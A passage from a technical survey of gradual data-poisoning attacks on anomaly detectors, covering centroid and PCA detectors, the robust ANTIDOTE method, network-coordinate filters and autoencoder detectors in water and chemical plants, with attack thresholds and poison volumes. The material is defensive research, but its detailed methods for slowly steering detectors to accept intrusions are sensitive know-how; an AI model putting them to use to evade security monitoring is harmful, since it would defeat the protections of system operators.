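With α = 0 this is the old ceiling. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, the ceiling is 0.058 radii with a cap of 0.5% and 0.063 with a cap of 1%, so tolerating a few false alarms raises it only slightly. The proof also assumes that the honest data is symmetric about c₀ along the line of attack. Otherwise a reset could push the centre towards the intrusion.

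If the operator sets the cap α too low, ordinary fluctuations will keep learning switched off nearly all the time, and if it is too high, the attack can stay below it. Legitimate drift is a bigger problem, because it also causes false alarms. A detector that returns to its old baseline whenever false alarms increase will not adapt just when its users' behaviour has changed.

Applying the cap also requires knowing which rejected points were legitimate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate before training on it. In their experiment, they measured the rate on 500 requests known to be clean. An operator would need a similar set and would have to keep it up to date without letting the attacker add to it.

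### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web server requests. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. For intrusions, they used 69 attack instances from 20 classes, generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing systems by attacking them. They adjusted the attacks to resemble the normal requests, for example by pointing them at the address of a real server. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, scaled so that long and short requests were comparable.

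Kloft and Laskov first gave the attacker full control and used the nearest-out rule, the hardest to attack. The detector had 250 training points and a radius that let 0.1% of them trigger an alarm. All 20 intrusions got in after the attacker had overwritten between 2% and 35% of the training set, at most about 88 requests. The centre moved roughly half as fast as the average-out formula predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute the shortfall to approximations, because the attacker has to send real requests and cannot simply place a point at the geometrically best position. Finding the bytes that best match a given point is computationally intractable in general, so their attacker stitched together pieces of normal requests and hid the result where a server would ignore it, such as in the body of a request type that doesn't need one. This makes the requests long and therefore conspicuous.

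Kloft and Laskov calculated the share of the traffic an attacker would need. They fitted a ball to 1,000 normal requests, measured the distance D that each intrusion lay beyond its edge, and applied the formula D/(1 + D).

| Attack class | Distance beyond the edge (radii) | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
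| Barracuda image execution | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Pajax execute | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| The other 15 classes | 0.153 to 0.179 | 13.2% to 15.2% |

They summarise the range as 5% to 20%, although the highest value is 15.2%.

These intrusions are far closer to normal traffic than the hypothetical one at three radii, so it hardly matters whether the detector forgets. An attacker with full control and n = 1,000 would need between 58 and 179 points under average-out, and between 60 and 196 if the detector kept every point. The exponential curve is still almost straight at these distances, so the growth behind the optimistic 2006 result offers no real protection against any of the 20 attacks.

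Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps, but less than the percentages might lead a reader to expect. On a site with a million honest requests a day, the attacker has to add between 58,000 and 179,000, or about one or two a second, which a single computer can send. At the institute, which received about 14,500 requests a day, between 850 and 2,600 would have been enough. Kloft and Laskov expect the necessary traffic to be prohibitive on highly visible sites, but the volume only becomes a serious obstacle on sites very much larger than these, or where the operator limits how much any one client can contribute.

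The predicted shares agreed well with simulation results. The most distant attack, an exploit of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, had a predicted threshold of 15.2%. Poisoning failed when the attacker had 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. For the closest attack, the ALT-N overflow, the predicted threshold was 5.5%, and poisoning failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. Kloft and Laskov judged a false positive cap of 0.5% practical on these data. With that cap, their bound guarantees safety only up to shares of about 5.0% for the ALT-N overflow and 14.8% for the IIS exploit, slightly below the thresholds in the table.

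These simulations drew honest requests at random, with replacement, from a fixed set of 500, so the average honest request could not drift. The ceiling's main assumption is that this average stays fixed, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic only under conditions designed to satisfy that assumption.

### When the normal data move

The limit depends heavily on that assumption, because honest traffic holds the centre back only if it stays in one place. If the honest mean moves to a new point μ, the centre's limit moves with it to μ + r · v/(1 − v) · a. The limit therefore restricts how far the attacker can pull the centre away from honest traffic, but not how far honest traffic itself can move. If the institute's normal requests had shifted by 0.1 radii towards the intrusions, an attacker with 5% of the traffic could have reached 0.153 instead of 0.053, enough for five of the 20 classes.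 An equal shift in the opposite direction would have reduced the attacker's reach by 0.1 radii.

The attacker's share of traffic also varies. Suppose a server receives 950 honest requests a minute by day and 150 at night, and an attacker sends 50 a minute around the clock. His share is 5% by day and 25% at night, so the ceiling rises from 0.053 to 0.333 radii. Whether he gets near the higher figure before morning depends on the length of the window.

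Many detectors keep several baselines, one for each service or user. The bound then applies to each baseline separately, and v is the attacker's share of the data for that baseline. An attacker who sends five per cent of a company's traffic may be sending most of the traffic that a little-used service receives. For a stolen user account, v can be 1, and then there is no limit to how far the attacker can move that account's baseline.

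The shape of the boundary matters less, because Kloft and Laskov show that the results also hold for kernel methods, which place the ball in an abstract space so that it can trace an irregular boundary around the original data. The proofs use only distances and angles, which also exist in the abstract space. However, the symmetry that the false positive cap requires can fail there, and there may be no real request that corresponds to the attacker's ideal poison point.

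### An attacker who has to plan

The derivations also assume the attacker always knows the current centre. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) study how much less effective the attacker is when he has to learn about the traffic during the attack.

They treat poisoning as a control problem, like steering a vehicle in gusty wind. At each moment the state consists of the victim's current model θ and the next honest data point z. The attacker replaces z with a point a of his choosing, and the model updates on a. He pays a running cost

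g = λ · g_nef(θ) + g_per(z, a),

where g_nef measures how far the model still is from what he wants, g_per measures how much he has changed the data, and λ sets the balance between them. He tries to minimise the expected total, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1.

The attacker can't calculate that expectation because he doesn't know the future data or the distribution they come from. Instead, he estimates the distribution from the traffic he has seen, samples future traffic from it, and plans a sequence of poison points. He sends only the first point, observes what happens, and plans again. This method is called model predictive control. In a second version, the attacker trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the points, and he no longer needs to know the victim's update formula.

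Zhang and colleagues prove that not knowing the data distribution raises the attacker's total cost by at most γ · C · ε/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest possible running cost and ε measures the error in his estimate of the distribution. If the data take finitely many values, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve the bound. The bound is loose for an attacker who looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99, the total cost can't exceed 100C, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. Their experiments are better evidence that this ignorance does little harm to the attack, since the attacks came close to the optimum on both supervised and unsupervised learning tasks.

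In those experiments, a greedy attacker, who takes the best immediate step, did poorly compared with one who planned ahead. Against the centroid detector, the greedy strategy is optimal because every step gains the same from any position. Planning helps when one step changes what the next can achieve. Under nearest-out, for example, a stored point can end up so far behind the moving ball that no new poison will ever replace it, and it then holds the centre back permanently. The attacker has to get rid of such points before they fall that far behind.

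The best time to poison a learner also depends on how quickly its updates shrink. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied classifiers that update their weights slightly after each labelled example. Their attacker knows the whole data stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples. When the updates stayed the same size or shrank slowly, and the attacker cared only about the final classifier, the best examples to alter were near the end of the stream. When the updates shrank quickly, the best examples to alter were at the beginning, and the learner was more vulnerable overall.

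In the centroid results, by contrast, the detector whose updates shrink is the harder one to move. The results differ because the attacks start at different times. Nelson and Joseph's attacker starts after the centre already includes n clean points, while Wang and Chaudhuri's can alter the first examples, when each one affects the model most. The centroid formula also shows the effect of early poisoning. With only ten clean points at the start, reaching D = 2 takes about 64 poison points instead of 6,389. Shrinking updates therefore protect a detector that starts on clean data, but they also preserve any early damage. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many recent versions of the model, so that no single version depends heavily on a few examples, but they did not test this.

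A small chance of control over each example can also be enough to harm a classifier. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) describes attackers who can change each training example with probability p, which is much like the share v, but must label it correctly. Earlier work had shown that such an attacker can raise the error on a test example of their choice.

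*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) proposes a standard for judging defences. A defence is weak if a simple attack succeeds by changing a few examples, and strong if no attack succeeds, however many examples it changes. For a centroid detector, whether a defence is weak or strong also depends on the intrusion. If the attacker controls 6% of the traffic and the honest data do not drift, a false positive cap of 0.5% keeps the expected displacement below 0.07 radii. This permanently rules out the intrusion three radii away, but the ALT-N overflow, which is 0.058 radii away, still gets through.

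## Do robust statistics stop gradual poisoning?

The centroid detector uses a mean and the PCA detector uses variances, and a single extreme reading can shift either statistic as far as an attacker likes. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a small amount of bad data cannot change much. Rubinstein and colleagues built ANTIDOTE from such estimates.

### Medians and breakdown points

Suppose five readings of traffic on a link are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 10. If an attacker raises the last reading to 1,000, the mean jumps to 207.6 but the median stays at 10, because raising the largest reading doesn't change which reading is in the middle.

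Measures of spread differ in the same way. The standard deviation uses squared distances from the mean, so one distant reading dominates it. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances from the median. In the original readings those distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAD is 1. Raising the last reading to 1,000 changes one distance from 2 to 990, but the MAD is still 1.

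| Readings | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 1,000 | 207.6 | 10 | 443 | 1 |
| 8, 9, 10, 1,000, 1,000 | 405.4 | 10 | 543 | 2 |
| 8, 9, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 603.4 | 1,000 | 543 | 0 |

The breakdown point of an estimate is the fraction of the data an attacker must control to move it arbitrarily far. An attacker can do this to the mean with a single reading, so in a large sample the mean's breakdown point is practically zero. For the median and the MAD it is 50%, the highest value possible. Once the attacker supplies more than half the data, there is no way to tell from the readings alone which ones are honest. In the last row, the MAD falls to 0 because most of the readings are identical.

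### How ANTIDOTE works

ANTIDOTE keeps the outline of the PCA detector and replaces the fragile statistic at each of three steps.

ANTIDOTE first centres the training data by subtracting the spatial median, the point μ that minimises the sum of the distances ‖y(t) − μ‖ to all the readings. PCA instead subtracts each link's mean. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a reading pulls on it in proportion to its distance, whereas every reading pulls on the spatial median with the same force.

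Next come the components. Among all directions w of length one, ANTIDOTE looks for the one that maximises

S(wᵀ(y(t) − μ)), with S = 1.4826 × MAD.

The factor 1.4826 makes S agree with the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. If S were the standard deviation, the method would be ordinary PCA. Nelson cites a proof by Li and Chen that estimators of this type have the same breakdown point as the measure of spread they use, which is 50% here.

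Ordinary PCA gets its directions from a standard matrix calculation, but no efficient exact method exists for the MAD. ANTIDOTE therefore approximates the answer with PCA-GRID, a search that Croux and co-authors published in 2007. The search starts from some direction ŵ and combines it with the axis e of one link:

w(φ) = cos φ · ŵ + sin φ · e.

PCA-GRID tries evenly spaced angles φ between −90° and 90°, computes the MAD of the readings along each resulting direction, and keeps the direction with the largest MAD. It repeats this with the axis of each remaining link, then starts another round with a narrower range of angles. After the last round, the current direction becomes the first component. PCA-GRID then removes the part of every reading that lies along this component and searches the remainder for the next one. Nelson points out that the robustness comes from the MAD and that the grid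 is only a way of maximising it.

The last step is setting the alarm cutoff. Plain PCA uses the Q-statistic, which assumes bell-shaped residuals, but large residuals were much too common on Abilene to fit that assumption. The Q-statistic still produced a sensible cutoff for plain PCA, but for PCA-GRID it vastly underestimated the spread of the residuals and would have flagged too much normal traffic. This is probably because PCA turns its components towards the largest swings in the data and so absorbs them, while PCA-GRID gives little weight to rare swings, so they stay in the residual and lengthen its tail. The Q-statistic also relies on non-robust estimates, which is why chaff could raise the cutoff.

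ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Its centre c is the median of the squared residuals, and its scale b is their MAD divided by ln 2. If the operator tolerates a false alarm rate β, the cutoff is

c + b · ln(1/(2β)).

At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold lies 9.0 MADs above the median, whereas a bell curve with the same median and MAD would put it at 4.6. The heavier tail reduces false alarms on legitimate traffic. The resistance to chaff comes from estimating c and b with the median and MAD, so a bell curve fitted with the same two estimates would also resist it.

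### ANTIDOTE against plain PCA

The tests used the same traffic and chaff as the attacks on PCA. Nelson reports both the false negative rate and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve shows the share of floods a detector catches at each false positive rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flood leaves a larger residual than a randomly chosen normal reading. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

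On clean data, ANTIDOTE's average AUC was only slightly below plain PCA's. ANTIDOTE also removed a weakness unrelated to poisoning. Floods between Chicago and Los Angeles left small residuals under PCA but large ones under PCA-GRID. One flow at Washington remained moderately exposed under both methods.

After one week of poisoning, the attacker's success rate against ANTIDOTE was about half his rate against PCA at any amount of chaff. For the locally informed attacker who adds 10% to the traffic on his route, this implies that ANTIDOTE misses about 14% of floods instead of 28%. The unpoisoned PCA detector missed 3.67%, so much of the damage remains. ANTIDOTE's results look better when measured by AUC. Its average ROC curve stayed close to the ideal with 10% chaff. It overtook PCA at only 5% chaff, and the gap widened as the chaff increased. Nelson also compared the 144 flows one by one, since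 a good average can hide a few poorly protected routes. ANTIDOTE did better on most of them, and where PCA did better, both had an AUC close to 1.

The ranking of the attackers also changed. The globally informed attacker, the most dangerous to PCA, was the least effective against ANTIDOTE. He had optimised his chaff to mislead PCA, so his failure is little evidence of how an attacker who optimised against the MAD would do. The uninformed attacker, who sends a fixed amount of chaff at random times, lost none of his effectiveness. Nelson attributes this to about half the readings shifting by a constant amount, which leaves two clusters that any subspace method has trouble reconciling. The MAD's guarantee also no longer holds once half the readings are corrupted. Still, the uninformed attacker did much less damage than the better informed attackers had done to PCA.

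For the multi-week attack, both detectors retrained weekly on simulated traffic with self-filtering.

| Weekly growth | Floods missed by PCA | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE | Chaff discarded by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises over many weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks | About 9%, nearly constant |
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks | About 9%, nearly constant |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks, then more | Peaks after a few weeks, then falls | Grows until most is discarded |
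| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks, then more | Peaks after a few weeks, then falls | Grows until most is discarded |

ANTIDOTE discarded a growing share of the chaff on the two faster schedules, which PCA never did. Self-filtering works again because ANTIDOTE compares each week's chaff with a baseline that has barely changed. Larger doses therefore stand out and the detector drops them, so the next baseline is cleaner.

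The filter improved much less on the two slower schedules. If growth of 2% a week compounds, the attacked links carry 49% more traffic after 20 weeks, roughly what the 15% schedule reaches after three. Yet ANTIDOTE never rejected much more than a tenth of the slow chaff, so it evidently adapted to volumes it would have resisted if they had arrived quickly. Its false negative rate on these schedules rose slowly and seemed to level off, so it did not miss many more floods. Apparently, a detector that accepts moderate extra variation on a route can still catch floods as large as those in the test.

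The simulated traffic had no drift of its own, which gave the robust estimates a steady majority of clean readings to rest on.

### Poison that looks ordinary

Robust estimators limit the influence of outliers, but gradual poison consists of inliers, points that the current detector accepts as normal. A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate will not move arbitrarily far. If the attacker in the five-number example changes the 8 to a 12, the median moves from 10 to 11 even though no reading is unusual.

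The same thing happens to a centroid detector with one feature. Suppose honest values follow a bell curve, the radius is three standard deviations, and the attacker supplies 5% of the data. By placing his points at the edge, he can move a mean by up to 0.16 standard deviations, or a median by up to 0.07. If he supplies 20% of the data, the figures are 0.75 and 0.32. Using a median more than halves the shift in both cases, but it also makes the attack easier. A point just beyond the shifted median has the same effect as one at the edge, so he no longer needs to place points near the edge.

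The median gives no protection when the attacker supplies all the data in the training window, because a robust estimate works only if most of the readings are genuine. In the invented example of the host whose intruder raised uploads by 20% a week, basing the alarm limit on the previous week's median instead of the average changes nothing. Uploads were 12 GB on all seven days of the first week, so the median and the average are both 12 GB, and the next limit is 18 GB either way.

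### Small lies in network coordinates

The attack that gave frog-boiling its name in computer security shows how well outlier filters handle malicious inliers. It targets network coordinate systems, which can help a file-sharing program find the nearest of thousands of computers without measuring the delay to each. Such a system gives every computer a position in an imaginary space, so that the distance between two positions estimates the delay between the machines. In Vivaldi, a popular design, a computer contacts a few peers, measures the real delays, and adjusts its position as if springs connected them. The peers report their own positions, so a malicious peer can lie about where it is.

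Zage and Nita-Rotaru proposed a filter against such lies in 2007. It compares a peer's stated error, the change in its position since the last report, and the measured delay with the last 64 reports, and discards anything outside an ellipsoid around them. A second filter uses a longer history. This amounts to self-filtering, because a report that fails either test affects neither the computer's position nor how the filters treat later reports.

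Chan-Tin and colleagues tested this defence on several hundred computers in PlanetLab, an international research network. Malicious nodes joined after two hours, when the coordinates had settled. Each first reported a position close to its victim's, then shifted the reported position by a small step δ each time the victim asked, until it reached a distant target. The researchers measured the median relative error, where relative error is the gap between estimated and real delay as a fraction of the real delay.

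With steps of 2 milliseconds and 11% of the nodes malicious, the error rose from 0.12 to 0.25 in a little over six hours. Attackers who reported random positions to a network with no filter had raised the error to 0.23 in the same time. A careful attacker could therefore do at least as much damage with the filter in place as a crude attacker could without it. Even when only 5% of the nodes were malicious, they pushed the error above 0.5 in under 15 hours.

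With steps of 10 milliseconds, the error reached about 0.6 by the sixteenth hour. Steps of 50 or 100 milliseconds gave only 0.4, and with steps of 250 the attack failed. The filter stopped the large lies it was designed for, but moderately small ones did the most damage.

Kaafar and co-authors proposed a defence that uses trusted nodes as well as statistics. A Kalman filter predicts each report's error from past errors and rejects reports whose error is too far from the prediction. Trusted nodes that communicate only with each other set its parameters. Chan-Tin and colleagues simulated this defence with 8% of the nodes trusted and attackers pushing the two halves of the network in opposite directions. The halves drifted apart until a node was on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other half as from the centre of its own. Yet even with 20% of the nodes malicious, the filter flagged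 few of the false reports and the median relative error did not change, so an operator who watched only that usual measure would have missed the attack.

Veracity, the third defence, uses seven other nodes as witnesses. Each measures the delay to a peer, and the peer's reported position counts as valid if at least four find an error below 0.4. On PlanetLab, with 15% malicious nodes and steps of 15, the same ratio reached 3, and no check failed. A majority vote resembles a median in that a corrupt minority cannot decide the outcome. The attackers did not need corrupt witnesses, because honest ones approved false reports that fell within the tolerance.

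Chan-Tin and colleagues argue that the problem is general. A node must accept some updates, and it has to judge them by recent history because network conditions vary widely, so anyone who influences that history can widen the range it accepts. Their experiments do not show how a median-based filter would have done, because the ellipsoid uses ordinary variances. Such a filter would probably force the attacker to take smaller steps. A harder problem is that when a victim moves, it reports its new position to other honest nodes, which may move in turn. The honest data are therefore not anchored the way they were in the calculation that limits an attacker with 5% of the traffic to 0.053 radii.

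### Why ANTIDOTE can still help

Unlike an attacker who reports false coordinates, an attacker who adds chaff to a backbone has to increase variance. The most efficient way to do that is with a few large bursts, which helps the defender because those bursts are outliers.

In the two-link network from earlier, normal traffic has a standard deviation of 10 units on link A and 2 on link B, and the attacker wants the single component to turn towards B. Leaving self-filtering aside, suppose he sends bursts of 37 units on B in a tenth of the readings, or 3.7 units on average. B's standard deviation rises to 11.3, and PCA's component turns to B. The bursts raise the MAD much less. Multiplied by 1.4826, it gives B a spread of 2.3, so ANTIDOTE's component stays on A and a flood on B still leaves a residual.

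Now suppose the attacker sends 16 units on B in a randomly chosen half of the readings. The standard deviation on B is only 8.2, so PCA's component stays where it was, though the higher cutoff could still hide a small flood. But B's readings now form two clusters 16 units apart. Their median lies between the clusters, their MAD is about 8, and the scaled MAD of 11.9 exceeds A's 10, so this time the robust component turns. The chaff takes about twice as much traffic as the bursts did, but no single reading is as extreme.

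The breakdown point refers to the share of readings an attacker alters, not the share of bytes he adds. Someone who increases the volume on a route by 10% can put all of it into a tenth of the readings or spread it over every one, and only the first choice keeps the share of altered readings safely below 50%. The locally informed attacker is somewhere in between, because his chaff may affect half the readings but most of it goes into the busiest ones. In a simplified example where a link's traffic is normally distributed and the attacker triples every excess over the average, the standard deviation grows by 109% and the MAD by 60%. This partial resistance is consistent with the finding that ANTIDOTE roughly halved the attacker's success.

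ANTIDOTE should therefore work well when one attacker disturbs a minority of readings on a busy network and the rest of the traffic is stable. It should work poorly on a profile built only from the attacker's traffic, or against chaff that affects half the readings or more. Legitimate drift in the attacker's direction would also weaken it, because the majority of readings, on which the estimates depend, would be shifting too.

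### Later work on subspace attacks

In 2010, Nelson left the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question. He thought it unlikely that any poisoning could ruin the detector completely, given its underlying estimators, but each of the three chaff schemes he tested either predated ANTIDOTE or targeted PCA.

Later theory drops the assumption that an attacker corrupts only some of the data. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) notes that existing robust versions of PCA handle a certain percentage of outliers together with small random noise, and considers an adversary who can modify the whole data set. It measures the adversary's success by how far the learned subspace turns. An attack with more freedom turned it further than the best rank-one change, in which every row is a multiple of the same pattern. The attacks were on ordinary PCA, so the result gives no failure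 rate for a robust detector. However, a breakdown point of 50% is irrelevant against such an adversary, because he alters every reading.

If every reading may be slightly wrong, the defender needs a different kind of guarantee. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proposes a variant of PCA that looks for subspaces in which small changes to a data point change its projection only slightly. *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies how accurately the true components can be recovered when data from a high-dimensional normal distribution has been perturbed. The error depends essentially on κ, the greatest length that a perturbation of size one can have after projection onto the true subspace.

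For a single component and an attacker who can change each link's reading by at most one unit, κ is the sum of the absolute values of the component's entries. A component along one link has κ = 1. If the component spreads evenly over Abilene's 54 links, κ is √54, or about 7.3, because small changes on all the links add up. Backbone traffic is closer to the even spread, since many links get busy at the same hours. But an attacker confined to one route can't change all the links. Abilene's flows cross 4.5 links on average, and one unit on each of those moves the projection by only about 0.6.

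## Are neural-network detectors harder to poison?

ANTIDOTE and the PCA detector it replaced both model normal traffic with a flat subspace, so they capture only relations in which quantities rise and fall in proportion. Neural networks can also learn curved or conditional relations, such as a water level that rises only while a valve is open. Two researchers who tested neural detectors in factories and water plants reported early in 2020 that poisoning mostly failed, but it mostly worked in a second paper they co-wrote later that year.

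### Learning to reproduce normal data

The detectors in these studies are autoencoders, neural networks with an encoder that compresses the input x into a shorter list of numbers and a decoder that approximates x from that list. The list is too short to hold an arbitrary input, so a network trained on normal data must rely on regularities in that data. After training, it reproduces normal inputs well and most others badly, and the size of the error serves as the residual. PCA works in much the same way, except that its encoder and decoder can only form weighted sums.

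Suppose a detector monitors a tank's level and its inflow valve. A level of two metres and an open valve are each normal, but during training the level never fell while the valve was open and the outlet was shut. If that happens, the network reproduces the combination of readings badly.

In the industrial detectors, the residual at time t is the largest error on any one sensor,

r(t) = maxᵢ |x̂ᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)|,

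where x̂ᵢ(t) is the network's copy of reading i. The detector raises an alarm only if r(t) stays above a threshold τ throughout a short window, which prevents false alarms from brief spikes. It also means that one well-reproduced moment in each window is enough to keep the detector quiet.

### Steering a detector towards one false reading

In an industrial control system, sensors send readings to a controller that runs pumps and valves. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) considers an attacker who has taken over one sensor, such as the level sensor in a water tank. The attacker wants to report a low level when the tank is full, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector receives the same false reading as the controller. However, the attacker controls only that sensor's data, and readings from the other sensors can be inconsistent with the false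 ones.

The detector retrains periodically on a mixture of old data and new readings, with self-filtering. The attacker knows its weights and its retraining schedule. He looks for a set of poison P that solves

minimise L(A, w*), where w* are the weights the network learns from D ∪ P.

Here A is the planned attack, D is the clean training data and L is the reproduction error. The poison must not raise an alarm when it arrives, and the retrained detector must not raise alarms on clean data.

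Choosing the poison is difficult because it affects the error on A only through training, which involves many small changes to the weights. Kravchik and Shabtai tried two methods. Interpolation moves the false signal part of the way from normal towards the attack, without calculating how the poison affects training. If the detector accepts the signal, it retrains and the attacker moves on from there. If not, the attacker tries a smaller step. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through training to estimate how a small change in the poison would alter the final weights, and therefore the error on A. It then adjusts the poison to reduce this error.

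### The claim of resistance

Kravchik and Shabtai first tested artificial signals, mainly sine waves, that ranged from −1 to 1. When the network processed 100 time points at once, interpolation could hide attacks that shifted the signal by up to 0.4, but this took more poisoned data than the original training set contained. When it processed short overlapping sequences, as industrial detectors usually do, success depended on where in the wave the attack fell. Both poisoning methods could hide a false rise at the bottom of the wave, where the reading stayed within its normal range, but neither could hide a significant rise at the top.

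They then used SWaT, a dataset from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, which contains seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. They selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings and could not hide any of them at full strength. Four got past the detector when weakened to between a third and 70% of their original magnitude, and one of these needed no poison because its residual was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked the other three, and halving the threshold blocked the one that needed no poison.

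Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that neural detectors that monitor physical processes resist poisoning better than neural networks in fields such as image classification or malware detection. They suggested that this is because the laws of physics constrain how the readings relate to each other, and because a network with few parameters can't learn to accept an attack without also getting normal data wrong. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments included no image or malware classifiers, so the comparison between fields relies on other people's results with other attacks.

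### The reversal

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) used the same two methods and network design and found that both methods could poison the detector. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended that work to more datasets. Neither paper cites *Can't Boil This Frog* or explains why the result changed.

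The table compares results on the seven SWaT attacks that appear in all three papers. The last two columns show how many poison samples the interpolation method needed when the network processed 2 or 30 readings at a time. Kravchik and Shabtai used sequences of two readings.

| SWaT attack | Kravchik and Shabtai | Later papers, 2 readings | Later papers, 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (threshold 0.1 in later papers) | Failed | 1 | 8 |
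| 7 | Failed | 1 | 15 |
| 16 (threshold 0.1 in later papers) | Weakened version, until they added sensors | 3 | Failed |
| 31 (threshold 0.1 in later papers) | Failed at threshold 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
| 32 | Failed | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | Weakened version, until they added sensors | 2 | 19 |
| 36 | Weakened version, until they added sensors | 1 | 32 |

Across four sequence lengths, interpolation succeeded in 25 of 28 cases and back-gradient optimisation in 20. The 2022 paper adds BATADAL (a simulated water network) and WADI (a small physical one), where each method succeeded in seven of eight cases.

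Kravchik and colleagues still see some inherent robustness, because the attacker often needed more poison than there was training data. This was true of many tests on artificial signals, but on SWaT, 14 of the interpolation attack's 25 successes took five samples or fewer. The detector retrains after each sample, so with weekly retraining, five samples would take five weeks. The 39 samples in the hardest case would take nine months, during which the plant's own drift might well undo the poison.

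### What changed between the papers

The later detector was not obviously weaker than Kravchik and Shabtai's larger model. For attacks 33 and 36, both monitored the same four sensors, yet even a much weakened attack had failed against the larger model.

The biggest change was in the attack data. Kravchik and Shabtai first used the attacks as recorded in SWaT. These recordings contain the false readings but not the true ones, so the researchers started from the readings closest to the attack that raised no alarm. For the later papers, they judged that trying to reconstruct the true readings would distort the experiment, so they simulated each attack by altering one sensor in a stretch of normal data.

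This gave the attacker a proper starting point, but it probably also made the attack easier. In a real plant, a false level reading makes the controller open or close valves, and the other sensors register the effects. Editing one column of a recording leaves the other columns unchanged. The readings from the extra sensors, which had defeated poisoning in the first study, may therefore have conflicted less with the false readings in the later studies.

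Scaling could explain some of the early failures. The later papers describe a network whose output stays between −1 and 1, and they scale normal data to between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves some room on both sides. Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the SWaT data to between 0 and 1, and in attack 32 the false level reached 1.814. They don't mention an output limit, but they cite the same earlier paper for their design. If their network's output also couldn't exceed 1, then with a threshold of 0.2 no amount of training could have made the detector accept a reading above 1.2. This would also explain the failures at the top of the artificial wave, but not why adding sensors blocked attack 36, which falsely reported a low level.

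The later tests on artificial signals were also easier for the attacker, because the threshold stayed at 0.2 while the range of the wave shrank from 2 to 1. This doubled the tolerated error relative to the signal.

No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The later papers refute the general claim that such detectors are hard to poison, but they don't show how well a detector would resist poisoning when many sensors respond to the false reading.

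### A plant that reacts

Kravchik and colleagues addressed that question with a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant in which twenty controllers try to keep conditions stable. The attacker falsifies one sensor's readings to shut the plant down. Preferably, the shutdown occurs after the false readings have stopped and in a different part of the plant from the sensor.

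One attack adds 7 units to a vessel's outflow reading for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve to compensate, and liquid builds up. When the true reading returns, the valve opens, the liquid rushes into the next vessel, and a safety limit there shuts the plant down.

Poisoning this plant was much harder than editing a recording. Each dose of poison made the controllers react, which changed the readings of other sensors and could set off an alarm. Doses also made the plant more likely to shut down, perhaps before the attacker was ready. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the other sensors would respond and another to predict shutdowns. With these models, interpolation worked for all four attacks they had designed, using between 4 and 11 samples. Without poisoning, the attacks raised between 73 and 349 alerts. After poisoning, three raised none, and the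 fourth raised 71, all immediately before the shutdown and too late to be useful. The researchers did not use back-gradient optimisation because it was too unpredictable on this plant.

Poisoning is therefore still possible when the plant reacts, but it takes a good deal of preparation. The attacker had to practice on a simulator, causing many shutdowns, and few real attackers would have a simulator that closely matched their target. Computing time matters less. The researchers call their methods too slow for real-time use, but an iteration on recorded data took less than a minute and a half, which is fast enough if the detector retrains once a week.

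### What if the attacker doesn't know the network?

Most of these tests assumed that the attacker knew the detector completely. Kravchik and colleagues relaxed this assumption on artificial signals. Some of the poison still worked when the defender trained the same network with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. They report success rates of 40% (13 of 32) for the Momentum optimiser and 28% (9 of 32) for Adam. However, their results table lists only 16 cases in which the poison had worked on the original network. Out of those 16, the rates are 81% and 56%, so the poison carries over much better than the reported rates suggest.

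Poison designed for short sequences usually worked on detectors that used longer ones, but rarely the other way round. In those tests, the researchers added all the poison to the training data at once, so the detectors had no chance to reject any of it.

The defender got the best protection by using a different type of network from the attacker's. The attacker prepared his poison on an autoencoder, and the defender used a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signal. The attack failed in all 70 combinations of settings. The poison still reduced the residual by about as much as it had on the attacker's own network, but not enough to bring the attack under the threshold. An attacker who suspected that the defender used a different network could aim for a larger reduction than his own model required, but the researchers did not test that.

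### Tighter thresholds and paired detectors

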